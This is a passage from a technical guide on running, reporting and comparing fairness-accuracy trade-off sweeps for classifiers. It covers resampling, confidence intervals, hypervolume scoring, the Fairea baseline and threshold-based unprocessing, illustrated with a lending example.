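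Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. A hospital might require the system to detect at least 85% of future cancers in each group and leave the rate unchanged for any group above that level. A sweep could raise this minimum step by step instead of lowering the permitted gap. Liang and colleagues' results suggest another option: collecting features that are more informative about the worse-off group. If this makes the features group-balanced, no point on the frontier is worse for both groups than another.

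### Finding the cause of a shape

The same shape can have several causes, but most of them leave other traces in the results or the data.

| Visible shape | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat stretch | One group has too few positives in the test set, so the gap can take only a few values | Count each group's positives and retest on a larger sample |
| Flat stretch | The shift hardly affects this measure, as when group shares change and the measure is demographic parity | Plot each group's selection, true positive and false positive rates separately |
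| Flat stretch | Repair has moved the groups closer together, but their features do not overlap yet | Measure the overlap at each step |
| Sharp bend | Many people have the same estimated probability, so their decisions all change at once | Look for ties near the decision threshold |
| Sharp bend | The training data contain too few records of one kind, so a few people carry most of the weight | Calculate the effective sample size at each step |
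| Sharp bend | The model has begun to approve or refuse almost everyone in a group | Check the selection rates and compare the model with one that gives everyone the same decision |
| Reversal of the gap | The sweep has overshot, or two corrections have added up | Plot the signed gap, then remove one correction or take smaller steps |
| Reversal of the error, which falls as the gap narrows | The training labels are biased, or the test population has a different mix of groups | Test on verified labels and on the original mix |
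| Scatter | The order of the training data differs between models | Measure the gap over many late epochs, or retrain with several orders |
| Scatter | The smaller group has few people in the test set | Repeat the sweep with different splits of the data |

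## How should a sweep be run and reported?

Researchers can prevent many of these problems, or at least make them easy to spot, through decisions they take before training the first model.

### Fixing the data and the two ends

A bank should split its records into training, validation and test sets before altering any of them, and then shift only the training set. If it resamples first and splits afterwards, copies of the same borrower end up in different sets. At the fairness end of the lending example, each repayer in group 0 appears about 2.6 times, so most of the group 0 repayers in the test set would also be in the training set, and the model would look better than it is.

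The bank also has to define where the sweep starts. In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) compared eleven ways of training a classifier. They gave every combination of group and label equal weight in all eleven, including the baseline, so their curves start from balanced data rather than the data as collected. On Adult, reweighing changed the baseline's gap only from 6.83 to 6.84 points, probably because the balancing had already made group and label independent. A reader who mistakes this baseline for ordinary training could wrongly conclude that reweighing has no effect.

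At the other end, the sweep should continue until the signed gap crosses zero. When Zeng and colleagues compared their method with feature repair, they varied the repair amount from 0.05 to 0.95 and concluded that repair does not reach perfect fairness. They did not test full repair, which might also have left a gap.

### Choosing the steps

Equal steps in the sweep parameter can give very unevenly spaced points, so a bank can start with a few evenly spaced values and then add more wherever neighbouring points are far apart.

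If the bank draws a new random sample at every step, neighbouring models differ partly because they were trained on different people's records. Zeng and colleagues use nested resampling, which changes the previous sample only as much as the new step requires. If the new step requires more records of one kind, such as repayers in group 0, they keep the old ones and add random records of that kind from the original data. If it requires fewer, they drop some at random.

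At t = 0.06, the bank's training set has 1,174 repayers and 1,826 defaulters from group 0. At t = 0.12, the bank needs 1,500 of each, so nested resampling adds 326 repayers and drops 326 defaulters. If the bank instead drew 1,500 of the original 2,100 defaulters afresh, about 196 of them would be people the previous sample left out, a change unrelated to the tilt. In simulations, Zeng and colleagues found that nested resampling was more stable than fresh sampling and gave a better trade-off.

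If t rises and then falls again, the records that come back may not be the ones the bank dropped. To avoid this, the bank can shuffle the records of each kind once and always take them from the top of the list, returning to the top when the list runs out. All the models in the sweep then share one random order, so the bank should repeat the whole sweep with several orders. If the learning algorithm accepts weights, the bank can weight the records instead of resampling them.

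Suppose the bank wants a demographic parity gap of 0.10. It can use bisection to search between t = 0 and t = 0.30, the point at which no defaulters from group 0 remain in the training data. At t = 0.15 the ideal classifier has a gap of 0.170, which is too large, so the bank tries the upper half of the range. At t = 0.225 the gap is 0.026, which is too small, so the bank tries the midpoint of the last two values, t = 0.1875. The gap there is 0.108, so the bank gets within 0.01 of its target with three models.

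The paper's pseudocode for this procedure seems to contain two errors. It calculates the midpoint as half the difference between the two ends of the range instead of half their sum. When the gap is too large, it lowers the upper end of the range, but it should raise the lower end because the gap falls as t rises.

Bisection also depends on an accurate gap at every step, since one bad measurement can send the search into the wrong half of the range, and it can't go back. In the lending example, four halvings narrow t to a range of about 0.02, across which the gap changes by less than 0.04. If the measured gap has a random error of that size, the error determines the result of any further halvings. Zeng and colleagues updated t 15 times, for a tolerance of about 0.00003. They also measured the gap on the training records. Validation data are safer, because a flexible model can fit the training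 records so closely that the gap among new people is different.

### How precise is a measured gap?

Suppose a model approves 80% of the 1,000 repayers from group 1 in the test set and 70% of the 200 from group 0. The opportunity gap is 0.10, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.035

The 95% interval extends about 0.07 (1.96 standard errors) either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.17. Group 0 accounts for 87% of the variance, so doubling the number of repayers from that group would cut the margin to 0.05, while doubling the number from group 1 would barely narrow the interval. To cut the margin to 0.03, with true positive rates near 0.80, the bank would need about 1,400 repayers from each group. At a base rate of 30%, that means more than 4,500 applicants from group 0.

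Comparisons between neighbouring models can be more precise, because both models judge the same people. Suppose group 0 has 200 repayers, and the next model in the sweep approves eight whom the first model refused and refuses two whom it approved. The group's true positive rate then rises by 0.03. The margin of error on that change is about 0.09 if the two results are treated as if they came from separate samples, but 0.03 if only the ten changed decisions are counted.

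Averaging absolute gaps is also a problem because random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. When Zeng and colleagues aimed for a gap of zero on COMPAS, the absolute gap averaged 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.024. Signed gaps that varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.038 would give absolute gaps with almost the same average and spread. The method may have hit its target on average, but confirming this would require the signed gaps.

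### Repeating runs and selecting a model

These margins account only for the choice of test set. Training also adds random variation, for instance through the order of the data, so researchers need to train several models at each step. Jung and colleagues averaged four runs of each method. On COMPAS, their method had a gap of 5.2 points and Jiang and Nachum's had 6.0. The difference of 0.8 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.7, so four runs are not enough to tell which method has the smaller gap, though a dozen might be.

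Researchers who want a single model from a sweep need a rule for choosing it. Jung and colleagues chose the model with the smallest gap among those with at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy. Such a rule favours models whose measured gaps are, by chance, smaller than their true gaps. If ten models all have a true gap of 0.10, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.035, the smallest measured gap will average about 0.05. Testing all ten models on the same people reduces this bias, because their errors are correlated, but does not remove it. The bank should therefore choose a model on the validation data and report its results on test data that were not used to choose it.

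### Intervals for a whole curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, plotted one model's trade-off curve for COMPAS on two random test sets. One curve seemed clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 62% and 66%, even though both came from the same model. To avoid mistaking such chance differences for real ones, they constructed confidence intervals for the frontier, which is the smallest fairness gap that any model of a given type can achieve at a given accuracy. They calculated the intervals from calibration data kept separate from the training data.

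The upper limit comes from a trained model, using a lower limit L for its accuracy and an upper limit U for its gap, each with 97.5% confidence. Both limits therefore hold together with at least 95% confidence. If they do, an accuracy of at least L is possible with a gap no larger than U, because the model achieves it.

Suppose a model is right about 80% of 2,000 calibration records and has the opportunity gap from the example above, so that U is about 0.17. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the distribution, gives

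L = 0.80 − √(ln(1/0.025)/(2 × 2,000)) = 0.77

A rival model with an accuracy of 76% and a gap of 0.25 is then worse than it needs to be.

The lower limit is harder to justify, because a better model than the one tested may exist. Taufiq and colleagues train a few more models in the ordinary way and lower the limit until all of them are above it. They used two extra models, which shifted the limit for only 2 of 12 curves. This check is useful, but a better model could still exist. The upper limit holds even if the model is badly trained.

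The 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, so on a curve with many points, at least one interval will probably miss the true value. To cover all 11 points of a sweep at once, researchers can divide the 5% risk of a miss equally among the 11 intervals. In the example, this widens the margin for accuracy from 3.0 to 3.9 percentage points.

Taufiq and colleagues tested several fairness methods on Adult, COMPAS, celebrity photographs and online comments, and the intervals were narrow enough to separate good methods from bad ones. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to infer people's groups from the model's predictions. About 45% of the results from this method had a gap above the upper limit, compared with 2% for separately trained models with an ordinary fairness penalty.

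### One network for every trade-off

Those separate models required about 40 training runs of 100 minutes each. Taufiq and colleagues replaced them with one network that receives the penalty weight λ as an extra input. During training, they repeatedly draw a random λ and update the network to reduce error + λ × fairness gap for that value. Afterwards, they can enter any λ to get the corresponding classifier. Training took about 105 minutes, and the curve was close to the one from separate models.

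Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, train two sets of network parameters, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness. For each batch of training records, they draw a random α between 0 and 1, run the network with the parameters (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂, and minimize error + α × fairness gap. They adjust ω₁ in proportion to 1 − α and ω₂ in proportion to α. An extra term in the objective keeps the two sets from becoming too similar. After training, the user sets α to pick a point on the line between them.

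The method doubles the memory needed for the parameters and lengthens training by 36% on average. The paper reports that 100 trade-off levels on an employment dataset take 3.53 seconds, compared with 425 seconds for 100 separate models. These figures seem to be mixed up, because the paper's table of running times lists 3.53 seconds for one ordinary model and 4.25 seconds for the new method. The correct comparison would be 4.25 seconds with 353 seconds, which is still a large saving.

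When Han and colleagues trained two networks separately and averaged their parameters, the resulting network (α = 0.5) had a high error rate. A bank therefore cannot train one network at each end of a data sweep and average their parameters to get the models in between. Han and colleagues also measure the gap between groups' average predicted scores, which can be zero even when approval rates differ. If everyone in one group scores 0.6, while 60% of the other group score 1 and the rest score 0, both averages are 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of the first group and 60% of the second.

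Both methods vary a penalty and leave the training data unchanged, so neither shows what happens when a sweep relies on copies of a few people, when repair removes useful information, or when a new group mix changes what the model learns. With unlimited data, a penalty and a tilt lead to the same ideal classifiers, but they may not with a small dataset. All the points on the smooth curves come from one training run and share its random errors, so the smoothness is not evidence of greater certainty, although Han and colleagues interpret it as a sign of stability. Researchers could in principle give a network the tilt t as an input, since a tilt amounts to a set of record weights, but they would still need to train some separate models to check the result.

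### How close can limited data come to the frontier?

Limited training data also keep a model from reaching the point on the frontier its designer is aiming for. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, first released in August 2025 and revised in October 2026) analyses this shortfall for a single linear model that predicts a number for two groups. It measures fairness by the difference between the groups' mean squared errors and moves along the frontier by changing the weight on one group's error. This weight is the mixture weight m, so the results apply to sweeps over group shares.

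With one feature, the best shared slope for a given m is

β = (m v₀β₀ + (1 − m)v₁β₁)/(m v₀ + (1 − m)v₁)

where β₀ and β₁ are the best slopes for each group alone, and v₀ and v₁ are the average squared values of the feature. If m is 0.5 and v₀ is four times v₁, the shared slope gives 80% of the weight to β₀. Equal concern for the groups' errors therefore does not mean an equal compromise between their slopes.

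If a bank already knows v₀ and v₁, perhaps from a large file of applicants whose repayment it never observed, it should estimate each group's slope separately and put the estimates into the formula. This provably minimizes the worst-case expected loss, and the expected shortfall does not depend on how much the two slopes differ. If the bank has to estimate v₀ and v₁ from the same records, ordinary weighted least squares is the best method up to a constant factor. The shortfall then includes an extra term that grows with the squared difference between the slopes and disappears when m is 0 or 1.

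These results give a rule for dividing a fixed number of records between the groups. When v₀ and v₁ are known, the limit on the shortfall has the form A/n₀ + B/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records from each group, and this limit is smallest when n₀/n₁ = √(A/B). If both groups have the same noise and spread, A is proportional to m² and B to (1 − m)², so group 0's best share is m. The extra term adds about the same amount C to both A and B, which changes the best ratio to √((A + C)/(B + C)). With m = 0.7, A = 0.49 and B = 0.09, group 0's best share is 70% if C is zero and 56% if C is 0.5. As the groups' slopes move further apart, the best share approaches one half.

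Simulations agreed with this. With known spreads, the loss was lowest when one group supplied 71% of the records, close to the predicted 73%. With unknown spreads, the best share moved towards one half as the slopes diverged.

For a group that is 10% of the population, the rule of Rolf and colleagues gave 25% of the records, while the rule above gives 10% if m is 0.1 and C is zero. In their example, a group's loss depended on its own records, whereas here both groups share one slope, to which the smaller group contributes little. A bank therefore needs some idea of how much the groups have in common before it chooses the shares.

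Limited data can also change how errors are divided between the groups. Near the best slope, a small mistake in the slope hardly affects the weighted loss, because the fall in one group's error almost offsets the rise in the other's. Each group's error changes much more, so a model can come close to the intended weighted loss and still miss the intended gap between the groups.

The researchers also bounded the shortfall for all values of m at once, so the bank can look at the whole fitted curve before choosing m. With high probability, every fitted model's pair of group errors is within a constant times √(d/n₀) + √(d/n₁), plus smaller terms, of its target, where d is the number of features. To halve the bound, the bank needs about four times as many records from each group. The constant depends on facts about the population that the bank does not know, so the bound cannot replace intervals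 measured on test data. The proofs are for linear regression, but the same effects appear in an approximate analysis of logistic regression.

### The classifier that always answers "no"

Jung and colleagues point out that 75.2% of the people in the Adult dataset have the negative label. A classifier that predicts the negative label for everyone is therefore 75.2% accurate, and it has no gap between groups in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

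Every sweep should be compared with a program that always answers "no", and with mixtures of that program and the ordinary model. Suppose the ordinary model has an error rate of 15% and a demographic parity gap of 0.18. Replacing a random half of the model's decisions with "no" gives an error rate of 19.9% and a gap of 0.09. A fairness method that has the same gap but an error rate above 19.9% does worse than this random replacement.

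A selection rule that uses plain accuracy can also pick a model that always answers "no". If 90% of labels are negative and the ordinary model is 92% accurate, a model needs 87.4% accuracy to meet the 95% requirement. Always answering "no" is 90% accurate and has a gap of zero, so it wins. Jung and colleagues avoid this by using balanced accuracy, which they define as the average of the accuracies in the four combinations of group and label. Always answering "no" scores only 50% on that measure.

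Balanced accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy for the larger groups, as they acknowledge. Their version of Adult contains 1,669 high-earning women and 20,988 low-earning men, so one mistake about a high-earning woman lowers balanced accuracy as much as roughly 13 mistakes about low-earning men. Another 500 mistakes about low-earning men would lower balanced accuracy by 0.6 points and plain accuracy by 1.1, so researchers should report both.

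### What a report should contain

- The source of the evaluation data and its labels, with the number of positives and negatives in each group.
- The fairness measure that defines the fairness end, and the exact training distribution at both ends.
- Every value of the sweep parameter that the researchers tried, with the effective sample size at each.
- Whether the classifier uses a person's group when it makes a decision.
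- The number of training runs per step, and what varied between them: the split, the sample, the starting parameters or the data order.
- The rule for selecting a model, and the data on which the researchers applied it.
- Plain accuracy, balanced accuracy and the signed gap for every model, with intervals that cover both the test sample and the randomness of training.
- Each group's error rate, selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate at every step, so that readers can see who gains and who loses.
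- The dominated points as well as the frontier, because a method that reaches its best results only occasionally is less useful than the frontier alone suggests.
- The result of giving everyone the same answer, on the same plot.
- Each model's decisions on the test set, where privacy allows, so that others can compare models person by person and calculate other measures.

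## How can sweeps from different studies be compared?

On the Adult income data, del Barrio and colleagues' logistic regression had an error rate of 20.6% before any repair. Jiang and Nachum's classifier had one of only 16.5% after reweighting had almost closed the demographic parity gap. This difference in error is hardly evidence that reweighting works better than repair, though the reweighted model would look much better than the unrepaired one on a shared plot. One reason for the difference is that del Barrio and colleagues gave their models only five features.

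### What has to match

Two curves belong on the same plot only if the studies used the same dataset version, features, groups, fairness measure and evaluation data, and comparable base models. The classifiers must also have had the same access to the protected attribute when making decisions.

Datasets with the same name can differ between studies. Feldman and colleagues used 48,842 records from Adult, while *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 45,222. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) lists 65,123, which equals the full dataset plus the 16,281 records in its official test file, so it may count those records twice. If copies of the same record ended up in both the training and test sets, the measured accuracy would be too high.

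Some datasets may not be worth using for comparisons. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) left out COMPAS because earlier work had found serious problems with how its data were gathered. They also left out German credit, partly because its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. Chen and colleagues had compared men and women in that dataset.

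The choice of groups can change the gap more than a fairness method does. When Cruz and Hardt predicted income, their most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 0.38 across four racial groups, but only 0.16 when they used just the two largest. On two other tasks, the gap between the two largest groups was already below 0.01, which left almost nothing for a fairness method to reduce.

Studies also use the same name for different measures. For equalized odds, Cruz and Hardt report the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, Chai and colleagues add the two gaps together, and Chen and colleagues average them. The classifier from Setting 1 of the lending example has gaps of 0.20 and 0.05, so it would score 0.20, 0.25 or 0.125.

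Opportunity gaps are also hard to compare when studies count different labels as positive. In Chen and colleagues' version of COMPAS, the positive label means that a person did not reoffend. If another study uses the opposite coding, its opportunity gap is what Chen and colleagues would call the gap in false positive rates. Swapping the labels in Setting 1 would change the opportunity gap from 0.20 to 0.05 without changing any decisions.

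Base models need equally careful tuning. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes a separate search for the best training settings for each method on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, consistently affected the trade-off. Many earlier studies had kept such settings fixed, which favours the methods those settings suit.

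Studies should evaluate their models on the same people with the same labels, with each group making up the same proportion of the data as it does of the target population. This is because a baseline trained on different proportions can make a fairness method seem to raise accuracy. Even then, small differences between curves mean little without confidence intervals.

Differences in access to the protected attribute can skew a comparison and are easy to overlook. Wilms and Heitz's frontier for Adult was clearly better than the results of Liu and Vicente's algorithm, but Liu and Vicente's classifiers could not use the protected attribute, so some of the lead may come from the extra information. That information can matter a lot. In the lending example, the error rate after closing the demographic parity gap was 19.7% with the attribute and 49% without it.

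Rerunning the methods under the same conditions is safer than combining published curves. *ABCFair* (2024) provides a benchmark for this, with 10 methods, 7 fairness measures and 3 ways of recording the protected attributes.

### Scores for a whole curve

The clearest possible result is that one curve dominates another, so that for every point on the worse curve, the better curve has a point that dominates it. Often neither curve dominates, as in this example:

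| Point | Accuracy | Gap | Distance to ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.250 |
| A2 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| B1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.255 |
| B2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.261 |

The ideal point has an accuracy of 1 and a gap of 0, and the distance to it is

√((1 − accuracy)² + gap²)

Curve A wins by this score because A2 is the closest point. But the formula gives 0.01 of accuracy the same weight as 0.01 of the gap. If the gap counted three times as much, B2 would be closest, with a distance of 0.267 compared with 0.283 for A2. The score also depends only on each curve's closest point.

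Hypervolume uses the whole curve. Researchers choose a reference point that is worse than every result, draw a rectangle from it to each point on the curve, and measure the total area that the rectangles cover. With a reference accuracy of 0.70 and a reference gap of 0.20, the calculation for curve A is

- Rectangle for A1: (0.80 − 0.70) × (0.20 − 0.15) = 0.0050
- Rectangle for A2: (0.76 − 0.70) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.0090
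- Overlap, which would otherwise count twice: 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.0030
- Hypervolume: 0.0050 + 0.0090 − 0.0030 = 0.0110

For curve B, the same steps give 0.0024 + 0.0072 − 0.0008 = 0.0088, so A wins. Other reference points reverse the result:

| Reference accuracy | Reference gap | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.0110 | 0.0088 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.0260 | 0.0268 |
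| 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.349 | 0.370 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.756 | 0.791 |

Lowering the reference accuracy by 0.01 adds a strip 0.01 wide to each curve's area. The strip's height is the reference gap minus the curve's smallest gap. With a reference gap of 0.20, the height is 0.15 for A and 0.18 for B, so B gains more from every reduction and overtakes A at a reference accuracy of about 0.627. Raising the reference gap likewise helps the curve with the highest accuracy, which is also B. Moving the reference point farther away therefore shifts the advantage from curves with good compromises in the middle to curves with extreme ends.

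Published studies use very different reference points. The last row of the table follows Saini and colleagues, who set the reference point at an error of 1 and a gap of 1. The row above it follows *FairRF* (2026), which adds 0.5 to the worst observed value of each measure. With this reference point, the FairRF method had the highest hypervolume in 5 of 8 scenarios. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) uses the point (2, 1) for classification loss and fairness loss, a choice meant to favour fairness because it is harder to optimize.

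Saini and colleagues defend hypervolume because it rewards curves for covering a wide range of trade-offs and for lying close to the true frontier. A curve that dominates another also always has the larger hypervolume, but the converse is false. The score alone also cannot show whether a curve scored higher because it covers a wider range or because it lies closer to the frontier.

A classifier that always predicts "no" can also do well on both scores. On Adult, it has an accuracy of 0.752 and a gap of 0. If curves A and B came from Adult, this classifier would be closer to the ideal point than three of their four points. With a reference accuracy of 0.60 and a reference gap of 0.20, its hypervolume would be 0.0304, higher than either curve's.

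### Random replacement as a baseline

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, made a standard baseline out of such a program. Their method takes the original model's decisions and replaces a random 10% of them with the dataset's most common label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. A worthwhile fairness method should do better than these replacements, which use no information about people. The baseline joins the results, and researchers use it to sort each fairness method into one of five regions:

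| Region | Performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Falls |
| Good trade-off | Falls less than with random replacement | Falls |
| Poor trade-off | Falls more than with random replacement | Falls |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Rises |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Rises |

Fairea also measures how far above the baseline a method is. It draws a horizontal and a vertical line from the method's point to the baseline and calculates the area enclosed by the two lines and the baseline. If the baseline is straight, this area is a triangle, so a method that is twice as far from the baseline gets four times the score.

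Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found poor results in 49% of cases. In 15% of cases, the trade-off was worse than with random replacement, and in 34%, accuracy fell and bias rose.

Chen and colleagues extended the test to 17 methods, counting some variants separately, using eight prediction tasks and seven types of model. They built 1,120 baselines, one for each combination of task, model and pair of measures. They could use only 840, because the other 280 used the difference between the groups' error rates as the fairness measure, and random replacement tends to increase that difference. If the bank refuses everyone in Setting 1 of the lending example, the groups' error rates rise from 15% and 17.5% to 60% and 30%, which are the groups' base rates.

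Reweighing did best overall, with 77% of cases in the win-win or good region and 12% in the lose-lose region. The worst method, which randomly changes some of a trained model's decisions, had 13% of cases in the win-win or good region and 68% in the lose-lose region. Across all methods, 25% of cases were lose-lose.

The ranking depended heavily on the fairness measure. One method changes a model's most uncertain decisions to favour the disadvantaged group. Chen and colleagues tested a version of it that aimed for demographic parity. They found that 1.3% of cases were lose-lose when they judged it by demographic parity and accuracy, but 22.6% were when they judged it by the average gap in true and false positive rates.

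Chance probably accounts for some of the lose-lose cases. Chen and colleagues compared each run of a method with the average of the original model's runs. A method with no effect would lower accuracy in about half of its runs and raise bias in about half. If these changes were unrelated, about a quarter of the runs would be lose-lose and another quarter win-win. The researchers' significance tests are better evidence because they use all 50 runs. Performance fell significantly in 53% of comparisons, and fairness improved significantly in 46%.

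Beating random replacement is also a low standard. *ABCFair* describes random replacement as a baseline for the "worst possible" trade-off. In the lending example where 70% of applicants are in group 1, replacing every decision with the most common label closes the demographic parity gap of 0.347 but raises the error rate from 14.9% to 49%. The tilt closes the same gap with an error rate of 19.7%. A method could therefore add almost seven times as much error as the tilt and still beat random replacement. Beating this baseline is only weak evidence in a method's favour, although falling below it is strong evidence against the method.

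Later studies, including *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), have kept using this baseline. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) reports that most existing methods have a poor trade-off when compared with it. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) introduces FairHOME, a method for groups defined by several attributes at once, and tests it on 24 tasks with 30 pairs of measures. FairHOME beat the baseline in 87.7% of cases and was lose-lose in 3.8%, compared with 6.4% to 29.2% for existing methods. These percentages cannot be ranked across studies because each study uses a different mix of tasks and measures.

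### Putting base models on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt used a much stricter baseline: the most accurate model available, with a separate threshold set for each group. They argue that two mistakes made earlier comparisons unfair to this simple method. Some methods started from better base models than others, and researchers usually set the thresholds to close the gap between groups completely, while competing methods left part of it open, which lowers accuracy less.

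They corrected the first mistake by introducing "unprocessing", which keeps a finished model's scores but finds the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring fairness. They corrected the second by calculating the best thresholds for any permitted gap with linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under constraints.

In the lending example, an ideal model trained at t = 0.06 has an error rate of 15.1% and a demographic parity gap of 0.284. The tilt raises group 0's scores and lowers group 1's, so an applicant with a true repayment probability of 50% scores 0.60 in group 0 and 0.457 in group 1. Unprocessing makes these two values the new thresholds, which restores the untilted model's error rate of 14.9% and gap of 0.347. The tilted model's scores were therefore as informative as the original ones, and only its thresholds made it fairer and less accurate.

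Cruz and Hardt compared 20 kinds of model. Four were ordinary models, including gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The other 16 each paired one of five fairness methods with a suitable base model. Cruz and Hardt trained each kind with 50 random choices of settings in each of 11 scenarios, making 11,000 models. The six datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million records.

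In each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, without considering fairness. They then calculated that model's best thresholds for each permitted equalized odds gap, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on test data. In every scenario, this model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

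On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method combined with gradient boosting. Those methods had produced slightly better scores, and applying thresholds to those scores could then give better results. As one possible reason, Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods can use far more computing time than ordinary training.

The finding agrees with Hardt, Price and Srebro's proof that adjusting a model's thresholds gives nearly the best possible accuracy under equalized odds if the model's scores are close to the true probabilities. Other researchers have constructed examples where this adjustment is not nearly optimal, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. The experiment covered only equalized odds, tabular data, and methods with usable code, so results may differ for images and text. On the smallest dataset, a health survey, the intervals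 were too wide to rule out moderate differences.

This is indirect evidence about sweeps over training data. Both methods that edited the data changed features, and neither did well. Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing or a tilt, which in theory should perform the same as thresholds when data are unlimited. A researcher who expects a data sweep to do better than thresholds needs a reason to think retraining would improve the scores themselves.

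Separate thresholds depend on each applicant's group, which applicants may not want to disclose and the law may not let the bank use. Cruz and Hardt do not discuss this limitation. Their result still holds for institutions that may use the group, but others cannot use the winning method. Those institutions should be compared using only classifiers that do not take the group as an input. A suitable baseline would be the rule of Zeng and colleagues that sets each applicant's threshold according to the probability of belonging to each group, given the applicant's features.

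### Estimated frontiers as yardsticks

Comparing methods with each other cannot show how much room for improvement is left. For that, researchers need an estimate of the frontier.

Wang and others (2023) estimated the frontier for all possible classifiers by searching directly over the rates of correct and incorrect decisions in each group. They call unfairness inherent in the data aleatoric discrimination, and unfairness that comes from how a model was built epistemic discrimination. A method's distance from the frontier measures its epistemic discrimination. Chai and colleagues object that the estimated frontier can vary a lot because it depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate.

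They prefer a model-specific frontier, which is the best accuracy that any fairness method could achieve at each gap with a given type of network. This is a better standard for someone who has already chosen the network, because the network's limits don't count against the fairness method.

Some methods did better than earlier estimates of this frontier, which was supposed to be a limit. Kim and others had calculated their frontier by randomly reversing some of a trained model's decisions, so a method that works better than random reversal can exceed it.

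In the lending example, a bank that sets the credit score cut-off at zero approves 84.1% of repayers and 15.9% of defaulters. Suppose it wants to approve only 70% of repayers in one group, to match the other. If it does this by refusing a random 16.8% of the applicants it would have approved, it still approves 13.2% of defaulters, compared with only 7.0% of defaulters if it raises the cut-off instead.

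Chai and colleagues proved that combining random reversal with threshold changes can always achieve higher accuracy than random reversal alone at the same equalized odds gap. The proof assumes a mild condition on how true and false positive rates vary with the threshold. They also point out that the adjustments possible on training data can differ from those possible on test data, so a frontier calculated on one may not apply to the other.

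Their own frontier does not depend on any fairness method. They treat the true positive and true negative rates of the two groups as four unknown numbers, and find the values that give the highest accuracy at each permitted gap. They cap overall accuracy at that of ordinary training, and each group's accuracy at the best result from ordinary training on either the whole dataset or that group alone. The calculation is quick because it has only four unknowns.

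In tests on Adult, COMPAS and celebrity photographs, several methods exceeded the earlier frontiers for equalized odds. Along Chai and colleagues' new frontier, accuracy hardly fell as the equalized-odds gap closed, and they conclude that equalized odds and accuracy do not inherently conflict. Accuracy did fall noticeably along their frontier for demographic parity.

The curve may instead be flat because the calculation does not require that a classifier could produce the four rates. In the lending example with 70% of applicants in group 1, the highest possible accuracies are 84.6% in group 1 and 86.1% in group 0. Both groups would reach these accuracies with a true positive rate of 82.6% and a false positive rate of 12.4%, so the estimated frontier would show no loss of accuracy at an equalized odds gap of zero. But no cut-off on the credit score gives these rates, because a bank that approves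 82.6% of repayers also approves 14.5% of defaulters. The lowest error rate with no gap is 15.9%, one percentage point above the 14.9% from ordinary training.

The limits on accuracy can also be too strict. They assume that no fairness method improves on ordinary training, but Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient boosting. A method far below the estimated frontier may have little real room for improvement, and a result above the frontier is not statistically impossible.

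### Methods that can be adjusted after training

A comparison from June 2026, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, uses hypervolume to rank five methods. Three can be adjusted after training:

- YOTO is the single network of Taufiq and colleagues, which takes the penalty weight as an input.
- FairBayes trains a model in the ordinary way and applies the group thresholds of Zeng and colleagues.
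- GFB, the new method, uses the same thresholds but first trains the network to move scores closer to the thresholds that give exact parity. Relaxing the permitted gap slightly then changes many decisions back, so accuracy should recover quickly.

The other two, EPO and FairBiNN, need a new model for every trade-off. Sakata and Fukuchi tested ten trade-offs for each method, measured the demographic parity gap and repeated everything five times. UTKFace, like CelebA, is a collection of photographs of faces. The table shows average hypervolumes:

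| Dataset | EPO | FairBiNN | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

GFB has the highest hypervolume on CelebA and Adult, while FairBiNN has the highest on UTKFace and COMPAS. Sakata and Fukuchi first rescaled both measures so that the best result from any method was 1 and the worst was 0. They then placed the reference point slightly beyond the worst corner. For a method with ten undominated results, the offset was one ninth of the range, which makes a perfect score about 1.23 rather than 1. Adding another bad method would stretch the scale and change every method's score, so these scores aren't comparable with hypervolumes from another paper.

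Within the study, the rankings stayed the same on CelebA and Adult when the researchers moved the reference point closer or further away, and changed only a little on the other two datasets.

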